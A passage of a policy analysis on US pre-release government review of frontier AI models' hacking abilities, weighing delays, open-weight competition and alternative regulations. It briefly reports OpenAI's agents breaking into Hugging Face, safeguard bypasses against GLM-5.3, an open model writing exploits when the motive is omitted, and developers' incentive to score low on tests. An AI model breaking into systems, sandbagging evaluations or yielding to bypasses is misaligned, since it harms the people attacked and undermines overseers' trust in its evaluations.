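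Officials should therefore review the product that customers will get, including its tools and time limits, and review it again when the developer makes a major change to any of them. They can't review tools that customers build themselves, so testers can only try strong tools of their own and leave a safety margin for ones they didn't think of.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. AI companies run these tests constantly and have reportedly asked the government to exempt them from review. A developer might try dozens of variants in a month, many differing only in tone or answer length, and will discard most of them. If each variant had to wait a month for review, this kind of testing would end.

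Yet the users in an A/B test are real customers, and some of them may be attackers. If a service has 200 million users, a test on 1% of them gives 2 million people access to an unreviewed model. A blanket exemption would also be easy to abuse, since a company could call the first weeks of any release a test. SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes giving outsiders a model primarily to develop or evaluate it, so a company could similarly argue that an A/B test is not deployment because its main purpose is evaluation.

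A narrower exemption would meet most of the companies' need. It could cover variants of a model that officials have already reviewed, as long as automated tests show no large gain in hacking ability, the safeguards are at least as strong, and the company limits the number of users and the length of the A/B test. When a company adopts the winning variant, officials should still measure how much its hacking ability has grown since the last full review. Otherwise a long series of successful A/B tests would produce the same unreviewed 20-point rise as Rule A.

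### Combining the triggers

A review system needs a combination of triggers, because no single one is enough. A low compute threshold could identify the developers that have to take part. An absolute ability threshold would determine when a developer's model first needs a full review. After that, officials would require another full review when automated tests showed a large enough gain over the last reviewed model, or when the developer made a major change to its tools or safeguards. A time limit, such as the six months in Anthropic's 2024 policy, would guard against gains the tests had missed.

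Suppose the five versions in the worked example came out two months apart, beginning two months after the first review. Officials would fully review the version that scored 74 at month six, then do another full review at month twelve, or sooner if a version scored 84. The other four versions would each get an automated test that might take days. Officials would do one full review instead of five over the ten months, and the largest unreviewed gain would be 8 points instead of 20.

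Deciding who should run the automated tests is harder under a classified system. If developers ran them, officials would save time, but developers would need to know the test and the margin, which the NSA may want to keep secret. They would also have an incentive to get a low score. If the government ran the tests, it would need access to every version, which companies may resist even when no delay follows. Developers could instead run a public test on routine updates while officials run the secret one on a few versions chosen at random.

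Congress and the states are also considering rules based on ability. Nate Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, has introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents that would cover models based on their capabilities, an approach Mowshowitz called "tricky but in theory great" in the thezvi newsletter. A California bill introduced on December 7 could let the state limit how fast and how far AI capabilities advance, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Such a limit would require officials to measure gains more accurately than anyone now can, because an error could stop a company's work rather than just prompt another test.

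Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, would avoid the problem by regulating AI companies instead of individual models. Under his plan, which thezvi summarises, private auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety policy, and the government would supervise the auditors. The company, rather than officials, would use that policy to decide whether GPT-5.6 was a big enough change from GPT-5.5, and an auditor might discover a mistake only after the model was released. National-security agencies would still run their own tests, so they would still have to choose which versions to test.

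## What does review cost developers, users and competitors?

Delay is the easiest effect of review to measure, and the delays so far have been short. GPT-5.6 reached the public thirteen days after its limited preview began, and Fable 5 was offline for nineteen days. Critics also predict larger losses, with small developers falling further behind, foreign customers leaving, and companies no longer showing their models to the government. Most of the evidence for these losses is what people said they feared or planned to do, and some events since June suggest the opposite.

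### How long is 30 days?

The August framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, so the most important interval is the time between releases of a company's strongest models. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and Google's developer notes (2026). Google's row ends in mid-October.

| Company | Public releases of its strongest model in 2026 | Average gap |
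|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (February 5), Opus 4.7 (April 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (June 9), Fable 5.1 (September 1), Fable 5.2 (November 9) | 55 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 5), GPT-5.4 (March 5), GPT-5.5 (April 23), GPT-5.6 (July 9), GPT-6 Astra (September 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (November 17) | 57 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 19), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 19), Gemini 4 Argon (October 13) | 118 days |

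A 30-day review wouldn't make these gaps longer if developers kept working on the next model during the review. Anthropic would still release a new top model about every 55 days, but each would arrive a month late. For 30 of every 55 days, slightly more than half the time, a better model would be finished but still under review.

The gaps between releases are much shorter if cheaper models count too. Anthropic released eleven main models between February 5 and October 7, one every 24 days on average. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, used a slightly different list and put the average for the year to mid-July at 29 days for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI. Both companies had averaged more than 100 days in 2024 and a little over 50 in 2025. If the gaps keep shrinking, a fixed 30-day review will take up a growing share of each model's life.

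Review delays a launch by less than 30 days if the developer would have spent some of that time on final tests anyway. But officials have asked to receive models as close to launch as possible, so fewer of those tests are left to run during the review.

Review may also keep a company from using its own model. The framework reportedly limits which employees can use a model under review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) wrote that this limit seemed to cover the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company that uses its newest model to write code and run experiments would lose that help for up to a month, which could also delay its next model.

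### Have releases slowed since June?

The gaps between releases of top models have grown. Anthropic's averaged 41 days up to the release of Fable 5 in June and 77 days afterwards. OpenAI's averaged 39 days up to the release of GPT-5.5 in April and 69 days afterwards.

Each average comes from two or three gaps between releases and depends on which models count as top models. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released on September 22, matches Fable 5.1 on most work. Counting it as a top model would cut Anthropic's later average from 77 days to 51. Anthropic's releases of all kinds sped up, from one every 31 days before Fable 5 to one every 20 days from then until early October. Review may have slowed only the strongest models, or Anthropic may have spent the summer making cheaper versions of its existing models.

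OpenAI also slowed down for its own reasons. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August (Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). It also paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before launch because the model had triggered the company's safety protocols (Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). In late September, it called off the release of GPT-6.1 because of security worries (Hale (2026), *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). It released the first GPT-6.1 models within a month.

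GPT-6 Astra also went through the government's voluntary review. Altman said the release had taken longer than he hoped, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that officials had requested no changes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). By contrast, Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after talking with the administration. A review that leads to no changes may still reassure officials, but the public benefits little from the delay.

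### Defenders who wait

Security teams lose more from a delay than most customers do, because they are racing attackers. When the June order took Anthropic's models offline, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies were running out of time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models, and that the restriction left them even less. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also reports more than a hundred signatures on the executives' letter asking for the order to be lifted. The signers complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

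How much a two-week wait harms defenders depends on how quickly they can fix the bugs the model finds. Maintainers of open-source software took about two weeks to patch a serious bug that Mythos Preview had found. For a team with this speed and no backlog, waiting two weeks for the model doubles the time until the fix is ready. The maintainers who had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports would have lost very little, since they already had more bugs than they could fix.

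Gloster also worried about the ban on foreign nationals, because American security teams employ many of them. She warned that a blunt restriction can split teams, slow patching and push people towards workarounds that nobody can monitor.

Defenders also wait because the companies themselves limit access to their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI gave Astra first to business users in its Daybreak programme, and blocked the most advanced hacking functions even for them. Google offers a more permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive security work, but only to customers on an approved list, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). A rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is less likely than a large bank to be on such lists, and may wait longer for a company's approval than for the government's.

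### Small developers

Smaller developers complain that they can't read the framework, because the White House explained it only to a small group of companies. They also fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Nolan found that even companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit one, or what would happen if they did.

The usual reply is that most small companies have nothing to submit. If their models are open or well behind the best, they can release them immediately, while leading companies wait up to a month. Nolan noted that this could help companies trying to catch up.

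The reply works for a company far behind the leaders, but not for a small company about to build a state-of-the-art closed model. That company needs to know in advance what security the reviewers expect and how much time to allow. The expense would also take up a larger share of its revenue. If preparing for a review cost $10 million, an invented figure, that would be 10% of a year's revenue for a company making $100 million, but less than 0.02% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August.

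Amodei says Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by favouring rules that exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. But revenue and training spending are poor measures of danger, since a small company could build a model that is very good at hacking. Exempting models with low hacking scores would spare most small developers from review while still requiring it for a model like that.

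No one has yet shown that the framework has driven a small developer out of business or kept one from starting. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, nonetheless expects the administration to end up with something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The administration could settle part of the argument by publishing the rules, and large companies would lose only the advantage of knowing rules that others don't.

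### What customers did after the shutdown

The June shutdown showed customers that an American model could disappear on a Friday evening. Kahn wrote in July that the damage would outlast the order, because customers now knew they needed a fallback for anything essential. He found this view especially common in Europe, though American companies were also talking more about open models. The best open models are Chinese, and a company that adopts one faces a different political risk, because Washington might ban it.

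By August, Britain was assessing what it would lose if cut off from the best American models, Kahn reported, citing the Financial Times. The June order helped prompt the study. Advisers to Andy Burnham, who was expected to become prime minister, were drafting a plan to reduce the country's dependence on American technology companies. Britain also has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI, which it presents as a response to this dependence. Those sums are far too small to replace American models, but they could pay for a partial backup.

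Evidence that customers left is harder to find. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models, use of Chinese open models rose sharply around the time of the shutdown, but Axios linked the rise to cost-cutting. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to Bloomberg's sources. Its sales might have grown faster without the shutdown, but customers didn't leave in large numbers. Many may have kept paying for American models while testing a replacement, and revenue figures wouldn't show that until the next shutdown.

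Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that government control over releases was "hugely bearish" for AI companies, meaning that investors would value them less. Stefanie Kam of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore said in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) that American companies could adapt to narrow restrictions, but that sweeping ones might push innovation abroad.

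### Will companies keep sharing their models?

A voluntary system only works if companies take part, and the June order gave them a reason not to. Four days later, an anonymous cyber lawyer asked in Bloomberg Government why any developer would cooperate if it thought that the government's tests were inaccurate and that officials might act on them so aggressively. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, predicted that companies would spend their time "competing for political favors" instead of building better products.

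So far, the companies have kept cooperating. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic promised officials more early access than before, and the companies at the White House meeting in August agreed to the framework. But the government had just shown it could shut a model down, so their cooperation doesn't prove they trust it.

The lawyer's worry could still come true even if companies keep attending meetings. A company could submit every model and still stop looking hard for safeguard bypasses, or stop writing down what it finds. Researchers at Amazon reported a bypass in June, and within days Amazon's business partner had lost its two best products, so the next researcher who finds a bypass may hesitate to report it.

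American aviation addresses this problem by letting pilots send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Officials reviewing AI models could similarly promise not to restrict a model solely because of a flaw its developer had promptly reported and was fixing. The promise would need an exception for flaws too dangerous to leave in place during the repair, and companies would watch closely how often officials used the exception.

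### The "DMV for AI"

In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that he had ever said this. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company helps shape rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

Sacks warned in June against departing from Trump's pro-innovation strategy. He later argued that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. He wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" while China accepted no such limits. He said he considered frontier AI too powerful to centralise, while Amodei considered it too powerful to distribute.

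Amodei replied that whether regulation slows technology or protects ordinary people depends on what the rules contain. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there must obey more rules than an AI company does under federal law. He accepted that large chains find compliance easier, but thought the public was better off with food-safety rules. He also noted that China regulates some aspects of AI more strictly than the United States, and that America won the Cold War despite strict rules on nuclear material.

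Some of these comparisons are weak. A sandwich shop doesn't have to wait a month for inspectors to examine each new item before selling it. The Chinese rules Kahn mentioned cover data labelling and the marking of AI-generated content, and would hardly delay a model that is good at hacking. Kahn's stronger point is that an industry can be both regulated and competitive, a possibility that Sacks's argument largely excludes.

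Sacks predicts queues, which form when models arrive faster than reviewers finish with them. By May, CAISI had averaged about two evaluations a month. The three companies in the table together released about 1.3 new top models a month, so CAISI could have kept up. By Segreto's broader count, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would have submitted 1.9 models a month, nearly all it could review, and a few more from Google, Meta and xAI would have started a queue. Sacks is therefore right about a system that reviews every version with today's staff, but probably wrong about one that reviews only the strongest models.

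### Evidence from drugs and medical devices

Medicine is a closer comparison than restaurants because regulators review each new drug and high-risk device before anyone can sell it. Economists have also measured the effects of these reviews.

The best-known finding supports Sacks. In 1962, Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) estimated that the change cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Later economists thought he had attributed too much of the decline to the law, since new drugs also became scarcer in countries that hadn't changed their rules.

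Thirty years later, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that the agency approved in this period and later withdrew. Delay had clearly harmed patients, and the agency reduced that harm by hiring more people while keeping the review.

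Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to market waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that followed it. Novel technology explained little of the difference, and approval became faster once the regulator published clear guidelines. Small companies were less likely to go first, which fits the idea that they could least afford the wait. The study is the best research support for the small developers' complaint, and it suggests that keeping the AI framework secret makes review slower as well as less fair.

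None of these results transfers directly to AI. Drug approval takes far longer than 30 days and requires expensive trials, so it should affect innovation much more than a 30-day AI review would. But a drug company has years of patent protection in which to recover from a delay, while a better model may replace an AI company's best one after only two months.

### Compared with the cost of an attack

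Cyberattacks have probably cost far more than any delay from review so far. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. In 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. The company's owner put its own costs from the attack at about $3 billion for the year.

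A rough calculation shows how often reviews would have to prevent a major attack to justify their cost. At a rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $5.3 billion in 30 days. Most of this would continue during a 30-day review, because customers could still use the older models. If the delay cost Anthropic 5% of that revenue, or about $270 million, one in every 37 reviews would have to prevent an attack as costly as NotPetya for the reviews to pay for themselves. If customers also lost twice as much as the developer, the figure would be one in 12. For a 13-day delay, it would be one in 86 without the customers' losses and one in 29 with them.

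The 5% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out any attacks that defenders would have prevented by getting the model sooner. The hardest number to estimate is how many attacks a review prevents. A review prevents an attack only if officials find a danger that the developer missed, the developer then fixes it, and the attacker can't use another model instead.

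## Can review of closed models work when open models follow within months?

Reviewing closed models can protect defenders for only a few months, because open-weight models have been reaching similar hacking ability about four to seven months after closed ones. In that time, defenders with early access can fix some of the flaws a new model finds. But a review of American closed models can't keep the ability away from foreign armies or organised criminals for long. Each day that officials hold a model before defenders get it also leaves defenders less time to fix those flaws.

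### When the weights are public

Most safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access, as AISI points out.

An open model may refuse very little even before anyone retrains it to be more compliant. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused when they gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without stating a malicious purpose, so an attacker would only have to leave out the motive.

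Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that the safeguards included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who runs a private copy of the model can leave out both systems.

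Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the result is believable given what CAISI found in the earlier model.

Open weights also have advantages for defenders. A hospital can run the model without sending its data to anyone, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model, which has mattered more to customers since the June shutdown. Z.ai argues that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

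### Finding flaws and finishing attacks

GLM-5.2 came out four days after Commerce's order against Anthropic. The security company Semgrep said the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 in some tests. Researchers told the Wall Street Journal that it matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), though that headline is much broader than the researchers' claim. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the leading American models.

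The claims about finding bugs may well be right, since older models were already good at that. Building exploits is harder, and GLM-5.2 was well behind at it. On ExploitBench, the test built from real flaws in Chrome, CAISI scored it at 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. In AISI's simulated company network, it reached step 11 of 32 on average.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caused more alarm in July. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and blamed data-centre bans and the push for officials to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

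Skill at building web pages is weak evidence of hacking ability. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it didn't produce the most serious kind of exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models did so for 20 on average. It reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But it took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on July 27, less than four months after Anthropic announced the first model that could take over the whole network.

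GLM-5.3 then narrowed the gap in building exploits, producing working ones in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). It still had difficulty with complete attacks; the security firm Irregular found that it could finish 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

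### How long is the lead?

Researchers estimate closed models' lead by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open model. In July, AISI reported that the open model GLM-5.2 was comparable on tests of individual hacking skills to closed models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, it was comparable to one released just under seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second figure less because it has fewer networks than skill tests. For most of 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind.

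In October, Barry used Epoch AI's combined hacking index to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This seems to conflict with the exploit counts. Six to seven months before August is January or February, when nobody outside Anthropic had Mythos Preview. Both results can be right, because the index averages many skills and GLM-5.3 may be unusually good at one of them. Defenders have to worry more about a model's best skill than about its average.

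Closed models have a shorter lead in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on December 3 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a lag of 3.4 months on the same firm's index earlier, when GLM-5.2 was the best open model.

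General benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. A developer can tune its model to a public test, or the questions can end up in its training data. Raschka's three-month figure therefore works better as a warning that closed models' lead in hacking could shrink than as an estimate of that lead.

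### What a month of review uses up

Suppose a closed model is ready today, and an equally capable open model will appear in four months. If officials keep the closed model to themselves for 30 days, the review uses a quarter of this lead, and other users have the model for only three months before attackers can download an equivalent. The table repeats the calculation for each estimate. Its last column shows how many serious flaws open-source maintainers might patch during the whole lead.

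| Estimate | Lead | Share used by a 30-day review | Patches during the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, individual hacking skills | 4 months | 25% | About 200 |
| AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 months | 14% | About 350 |
| Barry, combined hacking index | 6 to 7 months | 14–16% | About 300 to 350 |
| Raschka, general benchmarks | 3 months | 33% | About 150 |

By May 22, in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, maintainers had patched 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If they did all of this in the 45 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they were patching about 50 flaws every 30 days. At that pace, they would patch in seven months only about 9% of the nearly 3,900 serious flaws that the model had probably found. The pace may have risen since.

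A 30-day wait would therefore delay at most about 50 patches, and probably fewer, since the maintainers already had a backlog of about 455 reported flaws. The wait would do more harm to a company that can patch as fast as Mozilla, because it could leave many flaws open for another month.

A fix doesn't protect anyone until it reaches their computer, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. To use closed models' lead over open ones well, software makers will have to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, as well as find flaws faster.

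All these calculations assume that delaying the closed model doesn't change when the open one arrives, which may be wrong. If Chinese developers learn partly through distillation, training on a closed model's answers, they can't start until they can use that model. Delaying its public release would then delay the open model too, and a review might shorten the lead only a little or not at all. Nobody outside those companies knows how much they depend on distillation.

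### Why the framework left open models out

Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the August framework's exemption applies to open models from American companies, such as the chipmaker Nvidia. He described it as an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones.

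Officials haven't published their reasons for exempting open models, but an obvious practical one is that the strongest open models are Chinese, and Z.ai and Moonshot have little reason to give the NSA a month with an unreleased model. Including open models would mostly have burdened American developers who are trying to catch up. The best American open model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed leaders by Raschka's count, so exempting it reduces security only slightly for now.

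The exemption will be harder to defend if an American open model becomes good at hacking, because officials would have only one chance to catch a danger. Even without the exemption, an open model that matched Mythos Preview a year later could escape review, because the "state-of-the-art" standard keeps rising.

According to Axios, the framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Officials give up little by this, since they couldn't recall released copies anyway, and the clause doesn't settle what they might ask for before release. The Journal's sources expected that some exempt models could face review after a breakthrough in ability, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026).

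Nine days after the White House briefed companies, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) covered a WIRED report that officials were preparing to add open models to the voluntary testing once those models reached frontier ability.

It is unclear whether they did, because the framework was still secret in November. The records that the government withheld from Protect Democracy include only one version, which predates the reported change of plan. The records search may have missed a newer one.

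The government can still test a Chinese model without its developer's help. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service eleven days before it planned to publish the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI released their results four days before the planned date. They could warn people about the model, but they had no power to stop its release.

### What export controls can still reach

American export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can freely obtain. Even the Biden-era rule that put the weights of advanced models on the control list exempted published weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints".

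By that logic, officials have to act before publication. They could require an American developer to get a licence before posting a dangerous model, though a court might treat this as a restraint on speech. They can also limit the advanced chips that a Chinese company needs to train its next model, or try to stop it from distilling American ones. Chip controls can slow a competitor without its cooperation, but they don't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people around the world have already downloaded.

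Two Republican House committee chairs instead want to limit who uses such models. Their report of November 20 found that American companies are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

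These measures could keep a power company from depending on a model it has reason to distrust, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from using that model to attack the company. The recommendation to build American alternatives is also in tension with security review, because a successful American open model would give attackers another capable tool whose safeguards they could remove.

### Is review futile?

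Srsly Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that governments could no longer confine AI hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance reached a similar conclusion in July, telling CyberScoop, "It's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years on this." He doubted that a small setback for adversaries was worth the burden on law-abiding defenders.

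They are right about long restrictions. Even with Z.ai's two-week delay, the weights of GLM-5.3 were due out about eleven weeks after Commerce's June order against Anthropic. GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos 5, but keeping the order in force would have protected a smaller advantage each month while American companies went without the models.

The argument is less convincing against a short review. Fasano and colleagues describe the limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders. Anthropic has an interest in defending its own release plan, but five months to work on critical software is useful even if the head start is temporary. A review can also give early warning. If a closed model can take over a hospital's network today, an open one may be able to do it by next summer. Hospitals could use that time to prepare, but only if officials shared at least the general results.

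So far, the worst predictions about open models have not come true. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It also weakens the case for holding back a closed model of similar ability. But victims can take months to notice an intrusion and may never learn which model the attacker used.

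The order of access matters more than whether the review takes 20 days or 30. If closed models are seven months ahead of open ones and the government gets access a month before other trusted partners, those partners have about six months before open models catch up. If the lead shrinks to three months, they have two. Officials could give them the full three by letting hospitals and software maintainers start work on the same day as the government's testers.

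## What other rules could guard against AI-enabled attacks?

Most alternatives to secret review rely on publicity, outside inspection or penalties, and leave the decision to release a model with its developer. They cause less delay and raise fewer free-speech problems, but few could keep a dangerous model off the market. The main exceptions are the European Union's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would let the Commerce Department temporarily suspend a model, with a hearing for the developer.

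| Approach | Who decides on release | What the public sees | Can officials stop a release? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current American review | The developer, under pressure from officials | Almost nothing | Not under the executive order, though Commerce has used export controls | Up to 30 days, then a partner stage |
| State disclosure laws | The developer | Safety policies and model reports | No | None |
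| EU AI Act | The developer, unless the European Commission steps in | Little, since full reports go to the Commission | Yes | No fixed wait |
| British testing | The developer | Many test results | No | None required |
| Defenders first | The developer, sometimes with officials | Rarely the full list of recipients | No, though the public may wait | Varies |
| Private audits | The developer | Redacted audit reports | No | None |
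| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | Test findings and the developer's response | No | A fixed testing period |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless Commerce issues an emergency order | Safety policies, model reports and redacted audits | Yes, temporarily | None without an order |
| Lawsuits and prosecution | The developer | Court records | Only if a judge orders it | None |

### State disclosure laws

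California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate the developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Since January, developers have had to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish a safety policy and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. OpenAI has argued that these laws and Illinois's SB 315 share enough requirements to form the basis of a national law.

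Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published safety policy may also be breaking the law. Before, critics could only have embarrassed the company. In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

Disclosure does little for security if the law doesn't cover the incidents that matter. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it on that ground. Legislators could widen the definition without delaying any release, but they may struggle to agree on one. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had no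 settled definition of a reportable incident. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also objects to developers deciding what to black out in their own reports. She suggests that they file a full copy with a regulator, who could check what the public version leaves out.

Disclosure laws also raise a free-speech question, because they force companies to speak. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. States have a good argument for requiring reports that cover only hacking tests and incidents. The Supreme Court gives governments more room to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product, and a test score is much closer to that than a company's opinion of what counts as hate speech.

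### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the Act's computing threshold, which can be well before launch. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and several other American companies have signed, adds detail. For example, signatories should report within two days any incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

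Since August, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Published law therefore gives European officials a power that American officials had to improvise in June.

Companies that follow the code generally send the Commission their full safety report by launch day, so officials may have no time to warn hospitals or software makers, or to act before a developer publishes the model's weights. Supporters of the Act can reply that developers have to test their models before launch anyway, and that they don't lose weeks waiting for an available official.

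Britain's AISI has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it publishes many of its findings. Its reports on Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 gave defenders the kind of information that the American government keeps secret in its review.

The June order showed that AISI's access depends on Washington as well as on the companies. An international agreement might prevent a repeat. Kahn reported in July that Sam Altman wanted an American-led system in which at least Western governments would share AI standards in exchange for shared access to the technology. One of his ideas was to start with the G7, which includes Britain but not China. Without such an agreement, British testing is useful mainly because the results are public, so an American hospital can read them without belonging to any programme.

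### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already offer their strongest hacking tools to approved customers first, or only to them. Executive Order 14409 supports this approach. Besides the trusted-partner scheme, it directs CISA to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", according to the Federal Register. It also directs the White House budget office to look for grant money for AI systems that detect software flaws. Without such grants, a small utility may have access to a model but be unable to pay for it.

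Tiered access can inconvenience ordinary users less than holding back a whole model. When Anthropic split its June model into Fable 5 and Mythos 5, people who wanted help with an essay or a spreadsheet didn't have to wait. But the plan relied on Fable 5's safeguards, and it failed when officials lost confidence in them.

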